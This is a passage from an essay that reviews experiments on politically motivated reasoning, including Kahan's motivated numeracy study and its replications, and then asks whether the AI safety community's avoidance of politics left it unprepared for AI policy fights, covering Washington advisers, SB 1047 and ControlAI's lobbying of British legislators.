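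The other participants saw the same four numbers as results for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. When the first column was headed "decrease in crime", crime had fallen in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, so the data counted against the ban and fit the views of most conservatives. Swapping the headings left the arithmetic unchanged but made the data support the ban, which fit the views of most liberals.

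Overall, 59% of the participants got the answer wrong, which is worse than chance. Only people in roughly the top tenth for numeracy did well on the skin cream problem, which 75% of them got right. In the same top group, 57% got the gun ban problem right. This supports the claim that political content lowers accuracy, since both problems used the same numbers and the people solving them were about equally able.

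Answers to the gun problem also differed by party. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans (seven out of nine on the numeracy test) were 45 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly when it supported their side than when it contradicted it. Among less numerate partisans (three out of nine), the gap was 25 points. On the skin cream problem, left and right did equally well.

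Their explanation is that people do the hard arithmetic only when they dislike the easy answer. Suppose a numerate liberal sees the version in which the ban reduced crime. At a glance the ban seems to have failed, because crime rose in 223 of the cities that had one. She dislikes that answer, so she works out the proportions and gets the right one. A numerate conservative likes what he sees at a glance and stops there. If the headings are swapped, the conservative does the arithmetic and the liberal stops early. Less numerate people may be just as keen to look again, but they often can't find the right answer, so the liberals and conservatives among them end up closer together.

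If this is right, teaching people to reason better, as the rationalist community tries to do, could make political disagreements worse. But the estimate was imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so it could have been as small as 4. A tenth of the sample is about 110 people. Around 55 of them would have seen a gun problem, or perhaps 14 for each combination of party and version. The statistical model used everyone's answers, but few of those answers came from the kind of people the conclusion was about.

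### What other researchers found

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, report that one independent team had reproduced the result, in Australia, while six had failed to and three had mixed results. Kahan's side blamed the failures on small samples of people who were easy to recruit. In 2017 his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, published a post asking whether one of the failures, from a test of a method for reducing bias, was a convincing replication.

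*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), the largest of these studies, tested 3,000 people, so sample size can't explain its result. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't choose one later to suit the data. They found no general tendency for political outlook to matter more among numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues counted this as a mixed result, while other researchers have called it a failure to replicate.

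To address the complaint about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw the original numbers presented as evidence about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped almost equally with unwelcome and welcome answers (the coefficients were 0.110 and 0.111). On gun control, the original topic, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. The difference between the halves could be chance, but it is the opposite of what Kahan found.

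Even the party gap sometimes disappears. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,114 people on similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans read the data about equally well, although American politicians were fighting over all of these topics.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) partly supports Kahan. Yu and Opfer gave the skin cream and gun problems to 1,000 people. Participants' existing opinions predicted who would misuse their numeracy, but party and ideology did not. More numerate participants did better when the data agreed with what they already thought and worse when it didn't. The same thing happened with the skin cream problem, which is not a partisan issue. This suggests that people were protecting a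 belief and that their political group had little to do with it.

Yu and Opfer's data are strange, though. Their participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and were right 49.9% of the time, about what guessing would produce. More numerate people did worse than less numerate people whenever the correct answer was that crime or rashes had decreased. Political bias can't explain that result for rashes, because that problem was about a skin cream. Yu and Opfer also registered their plan only after analysing data from the first 429 participants. Their findings on belief and party are worth testing again, but they can't outweigh the studies with larger samples.

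In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand gave people imperfect but informative signals about whether political claims were true, then compared their new opinions with those calculated using probability theory. People who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking came closer to the calculated opinions, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased.

Surveys are harder to reconcile with this. *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, a 2025 article, reviews findings that the most reflective liberals and conservatives disagree more about climate change than less reflective ones do, and that the pattern is similar for stem cells, evolution and the big bang. But reflective people may know more about what the sources they trust have said. If a liberal and a conservative each read a great deal and trust different newspapers, their views will diverge even if both reason carefully.

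The claim that clever people are more biased looks weak for numeracy but stronger for political expertise. According to *From political to democratic sophistication*, a 2025 review, people who know a lot about politics are especially likely to reason toward the conclusions they want.

### How large the bias is

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments on partisan bias, with more than 18,000 participants. Each compared how people judge the same information when it helps or hurts their side. In a classic example from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated invented studies of whether executions deter murder. Both groups thought the research was better done when they liked the result, though only the result had changed. In another, from 2003, Democrats and Republicans liked the same welfare policy more when told that their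 own party in Congress backed it.

The average effect was a correlation of 0.245 between how welcome the information was and how favourably people judged it. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that when one randomly chosen person sees the welcome version and another sees the unwelcome one, the first will judge it more favourably about 64% of the time. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. The effect is real, but it doesn't overturn most people's judgement. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased.

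Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a psychology website how biased the average Democrat and Republican were, and each side thought the other was much more biased. This is a problem for the slogan as practical advice, because readers who agree that politics kills minds may be thinking of their opponents rather than themselves.

The gap also doesn't show what people are doing wrong. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, a 2026 article, distinguishes accepting weak evidence for one's own side from dismissing strong evidence against it. Yudkowsky accused people of both when he compared arguments to soldiers. An experiment with only a welcome version and an unwelcome one can't separate these errors, because either would produce the same gap.

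For the same reason, bias needn't lower average accuracy. The 9.3-point gap that Stagnaro and colleagues found might mean that people did about 5 points better than usual when they liked the answer and 5 points worse when they didn't. We can't tell, because every participant had a political topic and there was no neutral one, such as skin cream, for comparison. Yu and Opfer included both, and a simple average of their figures shows that people were right about 51% of the time on guns and 49% on skin cream. The evidence that people treat political information unequally is therefore much better than the evidence that they make more mistakes about it overall. The harm from this bias depends on how often the truth is unwelcome, which will be fairly often for anyone who belongs to a party.

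### When honest reasoning looks biased

All of these experiments face an objection that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand set out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. People with different politics usually have different beliefs about the facts, so someone who reasons well from their own beliefs can look biased.

In a made-up example, Ann and Bob agree that half of all studies are careful and always reach the right conclusion, and that the other half are sloppy and right only half the time. Ann is 90% sure that gun bans reduce crime, and Bob is 90% sure that they increase it. They both read a study that concludes that bans increase crime. Ann thinks a careful study had a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion and a sloppy one had a 50% chance, so she should put the probability that this study is careful at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. Bob should put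 it at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. They disagree sharply about the quality of the same study, even though wishful thinking played no part in either calculation.

Ditto and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of explanation is notoriously hard to rule out. To reduce the problem, they included only experiments with closely matched information and excluded those that measured only a change in general attitude. Baron and Jost still argued that the experiments measured rational updating, and Ditto's team replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019). *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists prior beliefs among the field's open questions.

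The objection applies less to the table problems, where participants only have to say what the data show. Someone who thinks gun bans work can still see that a particular table counts against them. But a surprising result is a good reason to check one's arithmetic, so honest readers might take more care over tables that contradict their beliefs. When Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for participants' stated prior beliefs, the advantage of having the answer suit one's politics fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This suggests that most of the advantage was not due to those beliefs, though one survey question may not fully capture them.

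*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses the order in which people receive information to distinguish motivated reasoning from the influence of prior beliefs. The order in which a rational person learns two facts shouldn't affect their final conclusion, whatever they believed beforehand. But order can matter for someone who wants a particular conclusion. If people first learn that their party supports a proposal, they may discount the arguments against it, but they can't do that if they read the arguments before learning where their party stands.

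Little and Nunnari tested how party endorsements affect people's reasoning about real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They varied which party's endorsements people saw, and whether people saw them before or after reading reasons for or against the proposition. An endorsement from people's own party had more than twice the effect of a reason in favour on how they said they would vote. But it had no more effect when they saw it before the reasons than when they saw it after. People seemed to treat their party's support as information about whether the proposition was good, which may be lazy but isn't the same as distorting the evidence.

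A second experiment left the parties out and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for it if they learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12% more likely if they knew their side from the start. The order mattered this time, so knowing which side they would have to defend must have changed how they took in the information.

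This is the best experimental support for the part of the essay about treating arguments as soldiers. The participants had no party to be loyal to, yet being randomly assigned a side was enough to bias them. Earlier experiments had found the same bias in people assigned to opposite sides of a mock lawsuit, which weakens the case for singling out politics. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians, who argue for a living, may be more prone to this bias than ordinary voters. The same presumably applies to people who argue in comment threads, whatever the subject.

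The finding about parties is limited because the experimenters could assign endorsements at random only for propositions that had support on both sides. On abortion, most Americans already know where their party stands, so an experimenter can't control when they find out. Party loyalty may have more effect on such issues.

### Paying people to be right

People may give some wrong partisan answers without believing them. A Republican who tells a pollster that the economy did badly under a Democratic president may know better but enjoy saying it. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this by offering some people small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics. The payments shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. When people could also earn a smaller amount for admitting they didn't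 know, the gap shrank by about four-fifths.

If politics had destroyed partisans' ability to reason, offering them a dollar to be accurate would not have restored it. On these questions, many partisans either knew the right answer or knew that they didn't know it, and had given their party's answer because they lost nothing by doing so. Surveys that don't pay for accuracy therefore exaggerate how much the parties disagree about the facts. But people aren't paid to be accurate in ordinary political arguments, and an insincere answer can still mislead whoever hears it.

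Payments work less well on unfamiliar claims. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (2024) reports a study in which 350 people judged 20 short messages about research findings. The researchers chose findings that few people would already know and reversed half of them. All participants got $1.50, and half could earn another 10 cents for each message they judged correctly. Judgements remained largely partisan despite the payments.

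The two results are compatible. Paying people can get them to report what they know, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. Someone who must guess whether an unfamiliar finding is true will reasonably rely on their general view of the world, which for most people is partly political.

### Whether evolved loyalty is the cause

Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation resembles one that professional evolutionary psychologists defend. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in *Groups in Mind* (2010) that natural selection gave people specialised mental abilities for forming coalitions and competing with rival ones. In a 2017 essay for the online magazine *Edge*, Tooby argued that this should distort people's beliefs, because a true belief that everybody shares does not show whose side a person is on. Coalition members show their loyalty better by holding beliefs that flatter their group and that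 outsiders reject.

Most of the experimental evidence for coalitional instincts concerns how people sort one another. In *Constituents of Political Cognition* (2015), Pietraszewski, Cosmides, Tooby and others showed participants a series of people whose remarks revealed which party they supported, and later asked who had said what. Participants tended to confuse speakers from the same party, which shows that they had tracked party without being asked. When each party included both black and white speakers, participants sorted people much less by race, but as much as before by sex and age. The researchers concluded that the mind treats party, like race, as a clue to who is allied with whom.

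In *Strange Bedfellows*, Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2023) used alliances to explain why people hold odd combinations of political opinions. In their theory, people choose allies who resemble them, who share their friends and enemies, and on whom they depend. They then excuse their allies' misdeeds and play up their allies' grievances. On this account, a party's opinions are a collection of these defences and needn't follow from any single principle, so they should change when its alliances do. This would explain why, as a LessWrong member had noticed, support for health-care reform went with support for gay marriage.

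These theories make Yudkowsky's explanation plausible but don't confirm it. The memory experiment shows that people notice party, but not that noticing it makes them worse at reading a table. It also can't show that the ability evolved because politics was deadly for our ancestors, since the living Americans it tested could have learned to keep track of sides by growing up around teams and parties. The studies that do measure reasoning disagree about whether group loyalty distorts it. Yu and Opfer traced the bias to existing beliefs, while Little and Nunnari produced it by giving people a side to argue.

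Kahan and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't rely on ancient instincts. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so being wrong does that person no harm. But someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues can lose their trust, standing in the community and even work. Each person therefore benefits from believing what their group believes, although everyone suffers when a whole society does it. On this account, people are responding sensibly to high personal stakes, whereas Yudkowsky thought that the stakes of political arguments today are low and people react as if they were high.

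The partisan gap in Kahan's study appeared even though participants answered online through a polling company, where their friends couldn't see their answers. This favours Yudkowsky, because people who were only weighing the social consequences would have had no reason to misread the table in private. The gap looks more like the result of habit, though people could have formed that habit during their own lives rather than inherited it.

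The group in question may be a community such as a church, a profession or a neighbourhood, rather than a political party. In a post, the Cultural Cognition Project doubts that many people define themselves by ideology, since "only very odd people spend a lot of time thinking about politics". In this view, party is a rough stand-in for the communities people care about.

Kahan and colleagues also stressed that the problem is rare. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether cities should have fire departments, though governments are deeply involved in both. The problem arises when holding an opinion signals membership in a group. This supports reading the 2007 essay as a warning about party loyalty more than it supports a rule against discussing policy.

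### What helps, and LessWrong's own test

The simplest remedy in these studies is to present data more clearly. Yu and Opfer gave some participants the same figures as two bars of equal length, shaded to show the proportion of each outcome, so nobody had to divide. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%. People who saw the bars first also did somewhat better on the table afterwards (50%). The bars helped no more with guns than with skin cream, so they seem to have made the arithmetic easier without reducing any political bias.

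Little and Nunnari's second experiment suggests reading the evidence before taking a side as another remedy. Someone assessing a new bill can do this, but it is hardly possible for someone who has belonged to a party for twenty years. Paying people for accuracy, where it works, gives them a reason to care about being right. The 2025 review of political sophistication mentions scientific curiosity and mixed feelings about an issue as other things that can counteract bias.

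Discussion can help too, under good conditions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. The voters read balanced briefings, talked in small moderated groups and questioned experts. Compared with a similar group who stayed at home, Democrats and Republicans moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less. But they may have become more moderate without becoming more accurate, and few online forums can provide moderators for every conversation.

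LessWrong tried the same thing with far fewer resources in its 2012 experiment, *Is Politics the Mindkiller*, which contains at least one clear correction. During an argument about executions, a commenter implied that charities could save a life for about $500, and another pointed out that GiveWell's estimate was by then $1,600 to $4,000. In the follow-up, *Politics Discussion Thread August 2012*, someone advised opponents of abortion to support free birth control. Another member said that a Green's tactical advice to the Blues "always seems to boil down to compromising on at least half the Blue positions".

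Members evidently could catch each other's errors and biases in a political thread, but no one counted whether they caught more than they made. One commenter proposed the reverse experiment, seeing how long a person could go without discussing politics. This commenter had mostly given it up about a year earlier and found life noticeably better. OrphanWilde, the organiser, had gone through long periods without it and noticed no difference. Both were describing how they felt, which is a poor guide to how well they reasoned.

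A fair test would have been easy to design. The organiser could have given members Kahan's table, randomly labelled as data on a skin cream or a gun law, before and after a week of political discussion. If members had become worse at reading the gun law version but not the skin cream version, those who wanted to keep politics out would have had evidence for their view.

### "Mind-killer" or "hard mode"

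The experiments also help test whether politics is the mind-killer or merely hard mode. If politics is only difficult, better reasoners should still do better when they dislike the right answer, whereas if it disables people, their skill should stop helping. Kahan and colleagues found that numeracy made little difference when the data went against a person's own side, which favours "mind-killer". Stagnaro and colleagues, with a sample twice as large and five topics, found that numeracy helped just as much in that case, so the evidence on numeracy leans towards "hard mode".

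Players get better at a hard game by playing it, but experience of politics may not improve people's reasoning in the same way, since the 2025 review reports that the people who know most about politics are the most biased. That evidence can't settle the question, because strong partisans have more reason to learn about politics. An experiment would vindicate the slogan if people who practised judging political evidence, and were told when they were wrong, got no better at accepting unwelcome answers, while people who did the same exercises on neutral subjects improved.

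A version of that experiment would also test Yudkowsky's actual advice, which was about where to *learn* to reason. Researchers could teach one group to compare proportions using examples about gun laws and another using examples about skin cream, then test both groups on new problems of both kinds. None of the studies described here did this; they tested only how people handle political material with the skills they already have.

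## Was the AI safety community unprepared, and was the norm the cause?

Even if political content does only modest harm to people's reasoning, avoiding it could have done great harm to AI safety. Critics of the avoidance norm say that the AI safety community wasn't ready when governments took up AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that the norm was one of the reasons. The first claim could be right and the second wrong, because people neglect politics for many reasons unrelated to the norm.

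Being prepared could mean having proposals that a legislator can turn into a bill, people inside government who understand the problem, experienced lobbyists, or voters who will punish a politician for doing nothing. By 2023 the AI safety community had made a good start on the first two but had very few such lobbyists or voters.

### Before governments took an interest

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the AI researcher Katja Grace wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people in the community who feared extinction hardly considered trying to slow AI down. In her caricature of the conversation, they spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI, then give up. When someone asks whether they should try to stop others from building the dangerous kind, they reply that it would be delusional to try to coordinate so many people.

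Grace's first guess was that people should "probably" slow AI down, though she wasn't certain. She complained that others treated "of course not" as the obvious answer and then stopped thinking about it. She also thought they applied a double standard, because they were enthusiastic about enormous technical obstacles but despaired at political ones.

She argued that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Scientists in most countries have avoided human cloning without any treaty. To slow AI, people could persuade funders to pay for safer research, restrict the supply of chips, or help companies agree in advance on when to pause. In her view, many people thought slowing AI meant either terrorism or a perfect global agreement, so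 they dropped the subject before considering these more ordinary options.

Grace admitted that she saw only one corner of a large community, and that conversations in Washington might be different.

The best-known attempt at electoral politics before ChatGPT was Carrick Flynn's run for Congress in Oregon in 2022. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that got much of its money from FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $11 million to support him. Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Lost to Andrea Salinas* (2022) reported that the PAC spent at least another $800,000 in the final days attacking Salinas, his main rival.

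Salinas won the Democratic primary with 36.8% of the vote. Flynn came second with 18.4%, or 13,052 votes, according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put the combined spending of each campaign and its super PACs at $1,217 per vote for Flynn and $101 per vote for Salinas.

Flynn's second place out of nine was respectable for a newcomer, but the money seems to have hurt him as well as helped. Stites and Brynelson (2022) reported in *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* that Bankman-Fried's involvement dominated the headlines. Flynn's opponents accused his backers of propping up an unknown with less experience of government than four women in the race. Salinas had the kind of support that donors can't buy a candidate in a few months. The state's largest labour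 group had endorsed her, and she had worked for three members of Congress and served five years in the state legislature.

Flynn's campaign is hard for critics of the norm to use as evidence. His supporters plainly didn't avoid politics, since they backed him in a party primary with one of the largest sums in the race. They lacked experience, as one would expect of people who had only just stopped avoiding politics, but the same is true of anyone new to elections.

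### Quiet work in Washington

Grace was right that Washington might be different. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, traced the work of Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later oversaw technology and national security policy in President Biden's White House, and then became head of the RAND Corporation.

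In 2022 Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million for a fellowship programme that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By the time of the article, Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied mainly on three senators for AI legislation, and each of them had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

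These people had proposals too. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He testified to a Senate panel that September. Republican senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

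Politico quoted critics who thought the network was far too powerful, which suggests the movement was not unprepared. But the article may exaggerate how united the network was. Horizon said it pursued no policy goals and did not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI, and CSET said it decided for itself what to study. Some fellows presumably had no interest in extinction risk. Even so, the network helps explain how safety advocates influenced Biden's executive order on AI.

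Few readers of LessWrong seem to have known about any of this. In mid-2023 a longtime reader asked why nobody had trained spokespeople, made contacts in government or prepared answers to the obvious objections before the public began to care. In the discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment* (2023), a surprising number of people said that they or their colleagues had been preparing. One commenter had lived in Washington for about a year and a half, knew 10 to 20 people there who worked on AI policy, and had met perhaps 100 more. Most had started before 2022, and few spent much time on LessWrong. The commenter credited people there with successes such as limits on China's access to advanced chips.

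Another commenter rejected the question's premise. The commenter said that AI risk had become a respectable worry among leading researchers, that newspapers were covering it sympathetically, and that the British government was spending millions on safety. The commenter thought this could be called an utter failure only by someone who believed, as Yudkowsky did, that humanity would not survive without strict international treaties.

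The reader who had asked the question concluded that LessWrong had never been the centre of the work. This correction was useful but covered only one kind of preparation. Nobody in the thread mentioned a large group of voters, a union or a church that the community had recruited before 2023.

### Going public

Yudkowsky himself made the most conspicuous public appeal of 2023, in a March article for *TIME*. He wrote that he expected everyone on Earth to die if anybody built a sufficiently powerful AI under current conditions. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

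His institute, MIRI, followed in early 2024. It had spent most of its history on technical research and for years had regarded persuading the public as a distraction, but it now announced that it would put policy and public communication first. It thought that people at other organisations agreed with its views in private but watered them down in public, and that somebody should state them bluntly. By March 2026 it was one of the most public groups in the field. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had published their book for general readers in September 2025. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer, and the next month Soares spoke at the protest against the AI race in San Francisco.

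California came closest to passing a strong law. In August 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its official sponsors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

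The AI safety movement was competent enough to get SB 1047 through both houses less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, against some of the richest companies in the world. But a bill's supporters also have to make a veto politically risky. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he probably had more to fear from an angry technology industry than from voters who cared about catastrophic AI risk, and the community had done little to organise those voters.

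### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a small group that lobbied Congress called the Center for AI Policy, tried to measure the neglect of advocacy. In 2025 he went through the websites of organisations working on AI governance in the United States and used job titles to sort their staff into researchers and advocates, dividing managers and support staff between the two. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

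He thought this ratio was backwards because governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth little if there are few advocates to use it. He believed some researchers should become advocates instead.

The count has weaknesses. Green-Lowe did it alone, published no list of names, and classified people's work from short biographies. Some researchers also brief officials, though he estimated that the ratio would still be nearly three to one if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on this and did it half as well as professionals. He left out government employees, so the count misses people who had gone to work in agencies and Congress. A movement that needs technical rules for a new technology may also reasonably want more researchers than a campaign for lower speed limits does.

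To see who decided on the grants, Green-Lowe then examined the public biographies of staff at five organisations that together provide most of the money for AI safety. He found one person who clearly had experience of political advocacy, five who might have, and ten who had a little, for example from internships. Weighting these at 100%, 50% and 15% gave him the equivalent of five political experts, against 19 people with academic backgrounds, or about four for each expert. Counting the ten at 50% would have given 8.5 experts and cut the ratio to about two to one, so the exact figure depends heavily on the weights. But on any reasonable weighting, people who had done politics for a living were a minority of those who decided which political projects to fund.

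He also had a grievance, because most of the large funders had refused to support his group and he expected nearly all of its ten staff to need new jobs soon. This doesn't affect the counts much, but it is a reason to be careful about his conclusion that the funders had no rational grounds for preferring research. They may have disliked his group in particular. By mid-2025, two of the funders had started hiring people with policy experience.

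The interviews with 17 AI safety experts are consistent with this, since three said the field had underestimated the public and governments as a route to safety. One expert, Ben Cottier, thought the field should have had clearer arguments ready for when AI risk became mainstream. But the interviewers asked all 17 to name mistakes, and three is a small share. Those who didn't mention politics may have thought it unimportant or been more worried about something else.

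### Cold emails to Parliament

The best evidence of a missed opportunity comes from Britain. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, began emailing British legislators in late 2024 without any existing contacts. An ally of the group reported that its first 60 meetings had produced 20 signatures on a statement about the risk of extinction. People in AI safety who heard this were astonished, which suggests that they had badly underestimated what emailing legislators could achieve.

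In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that one adviser had briefed more than 70 legislators by mid-May 2025, often with a colleague. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were split almost evenly between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the legislators who hadn't supported the statement before a meeting signed it. Only about three full-time staff did this work.

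The assessment calls the campaign one of the fastest in recent British history, but its writers acknowledge that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Their own comparisons can also be read less favourably. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, or seven a month. ControlAI signed up roughly 46 in 16 months, or three a month, and reached 125 only by including the Lords and the smaller legislatures. But ControlAI had a harder start. The People's Pledge began with well-connected leaders and a demand that 61% of the public already supported, whereas most legislators had never heard anyone argue seriously that AI could cause extinction.

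A signature also doesn't show that a politician cares. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* randomly picked five of the MPs who had signed and searched for what they had said about AI. The commenter found that one of them, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the others, the commenter found either nothing or only remarks about deepfakes and data centres. Even Lake didn't seem to treat AI as one of his main concerns.

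ControlAI has had more success since then. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 members of the Commons and Lords, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described a similar bill in the United States. In November Lake was about to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

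ControlAI had not yet changed the law. The British government said that Sobel's bill was the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), and bills from individual members seldom pass. lgonza found that ministers had at least 530 meetings with the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

ControlAI's success shows that newcomers could get politicians to listen by 2025, but not that they could have done so in 2015, when constituents weren't yet using chatbots to write letters and few famous scientists had warned of extinction from AI. A fair criticism is that nobody tried ControlAI's method on this scale in 2023, when both had changed. When ControlAI started in December 2024, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction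 risk from AI.

### What each explanation would lead us to expect

The community was therefore better prepared to advise officials privately than its critics acknowledge, but badly prepared to win elections or organise the public. Any explanation has to account for both. The norm of avoiding politics is one possible explanation, and people have proposed at least six others.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it mattered |
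|---|---|
| The avoidance norm | People who spent more time on LessWrong took up politics later, and avoided politics of every kind |
| Fear of an arms race | People kept quiet about AI's power but not about other subjects, and stopped keeping quiet once a race had begun |
| US charity law | Groups did plenty of research and little lobbying, and lobbied sooner outside the United States |
| Funders' caution | Donors paid for research and private advice but not for public campaigns |
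| Recruitment from technical fields | People preferred research to advocacy even in groups with no link to LessWrong |
| Belief in a sudden takeoff | Those who expected AI to become overwhelming almost overnight did the least political work |
| FTX's collapse | The community lost influence after November 2022, but not before |

FTX's collapse is the easiest explanation to judge, because it came too late to account for why people had ignored politics for the previous decade. Flynn had already lost his election despite Bankman-Fried's help, and political work grew afterwards. The collapse may still have done damage. One commenter in the 2023 thread thought that few members of the public connected FTX with AI safety, but that officials and journalists did, and that opponents reminded them of it. Politico gives this some support, since it introduced effective altruism to its Washington readers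 as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". The collapse also removed the movement's largest source of election money just before AI became an election issue.

### Charity law and cautious funders

Most AI safety organisations in the United States are charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts. The law forbids them to support candidates but allows them to do some lobbying. A charity that opts for the clearer of two legal tests may spend up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $2 million could therefore spend $250,000 a year, enough to pay for one or two lobbyists.

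A charity that wants to lobby more can set up a sister organisation that may lobby freely, although donations to it aren't tax-deductible. The Center for AI Safety did this, and its sister organisation sponsored SB 1047. The law therefore makes research cheaper to fund than lobbying, which can explain part of Green-Lowe's ratio but not why some groups did no lobbying at all. British groups, which American tax law doesn't bind, weren't much quicker to lobby. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had studied existential risk since 2005, yet in 2024 ControlAI still found almost no other groups lobbying.

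The funders' choices fit the record better as an explanation. Open Philanthropy spent almost $100 million on CSET alone and paid for fellows who work discreetly inside government, while Green-Lowe's lobbyists couldn't raise enough to continue. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has argued that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they fear losing their influence with AI companies. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* cited her argument as worth discussing. Open Philanthropy had close ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Its spokesman denied that money influenced its views, but friendships could make its staff wary of offending the companies even if they didn't expect to profit.

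This explanation accounts for both the strong network in Washington and the weak public movement. Green-Lowe blamed the caution on the grantmakers' academic backgrounds. The avoidance norm seems a less convincing cause, even though many people in effective altruism had read the 2007 essay, because someone who has learned to stay away from politics doesn't pay for staff in the offices of leading senators. Open Philanthropy's choices look like a preference for experts over crowds, which is itself a political judgement.

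### Fear of an arms race

The main evidence that people feared a race comes from Andrew Critch, who says that influential rationalists kept quiet before 2015 about who would control AI. Transformer describes the same reasoning in the wider field, where people worried that drawing attention to superhuman AI would start a race to build it. They had some reason to worry, because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of such AI, partly inspired the founding of OpenAI.

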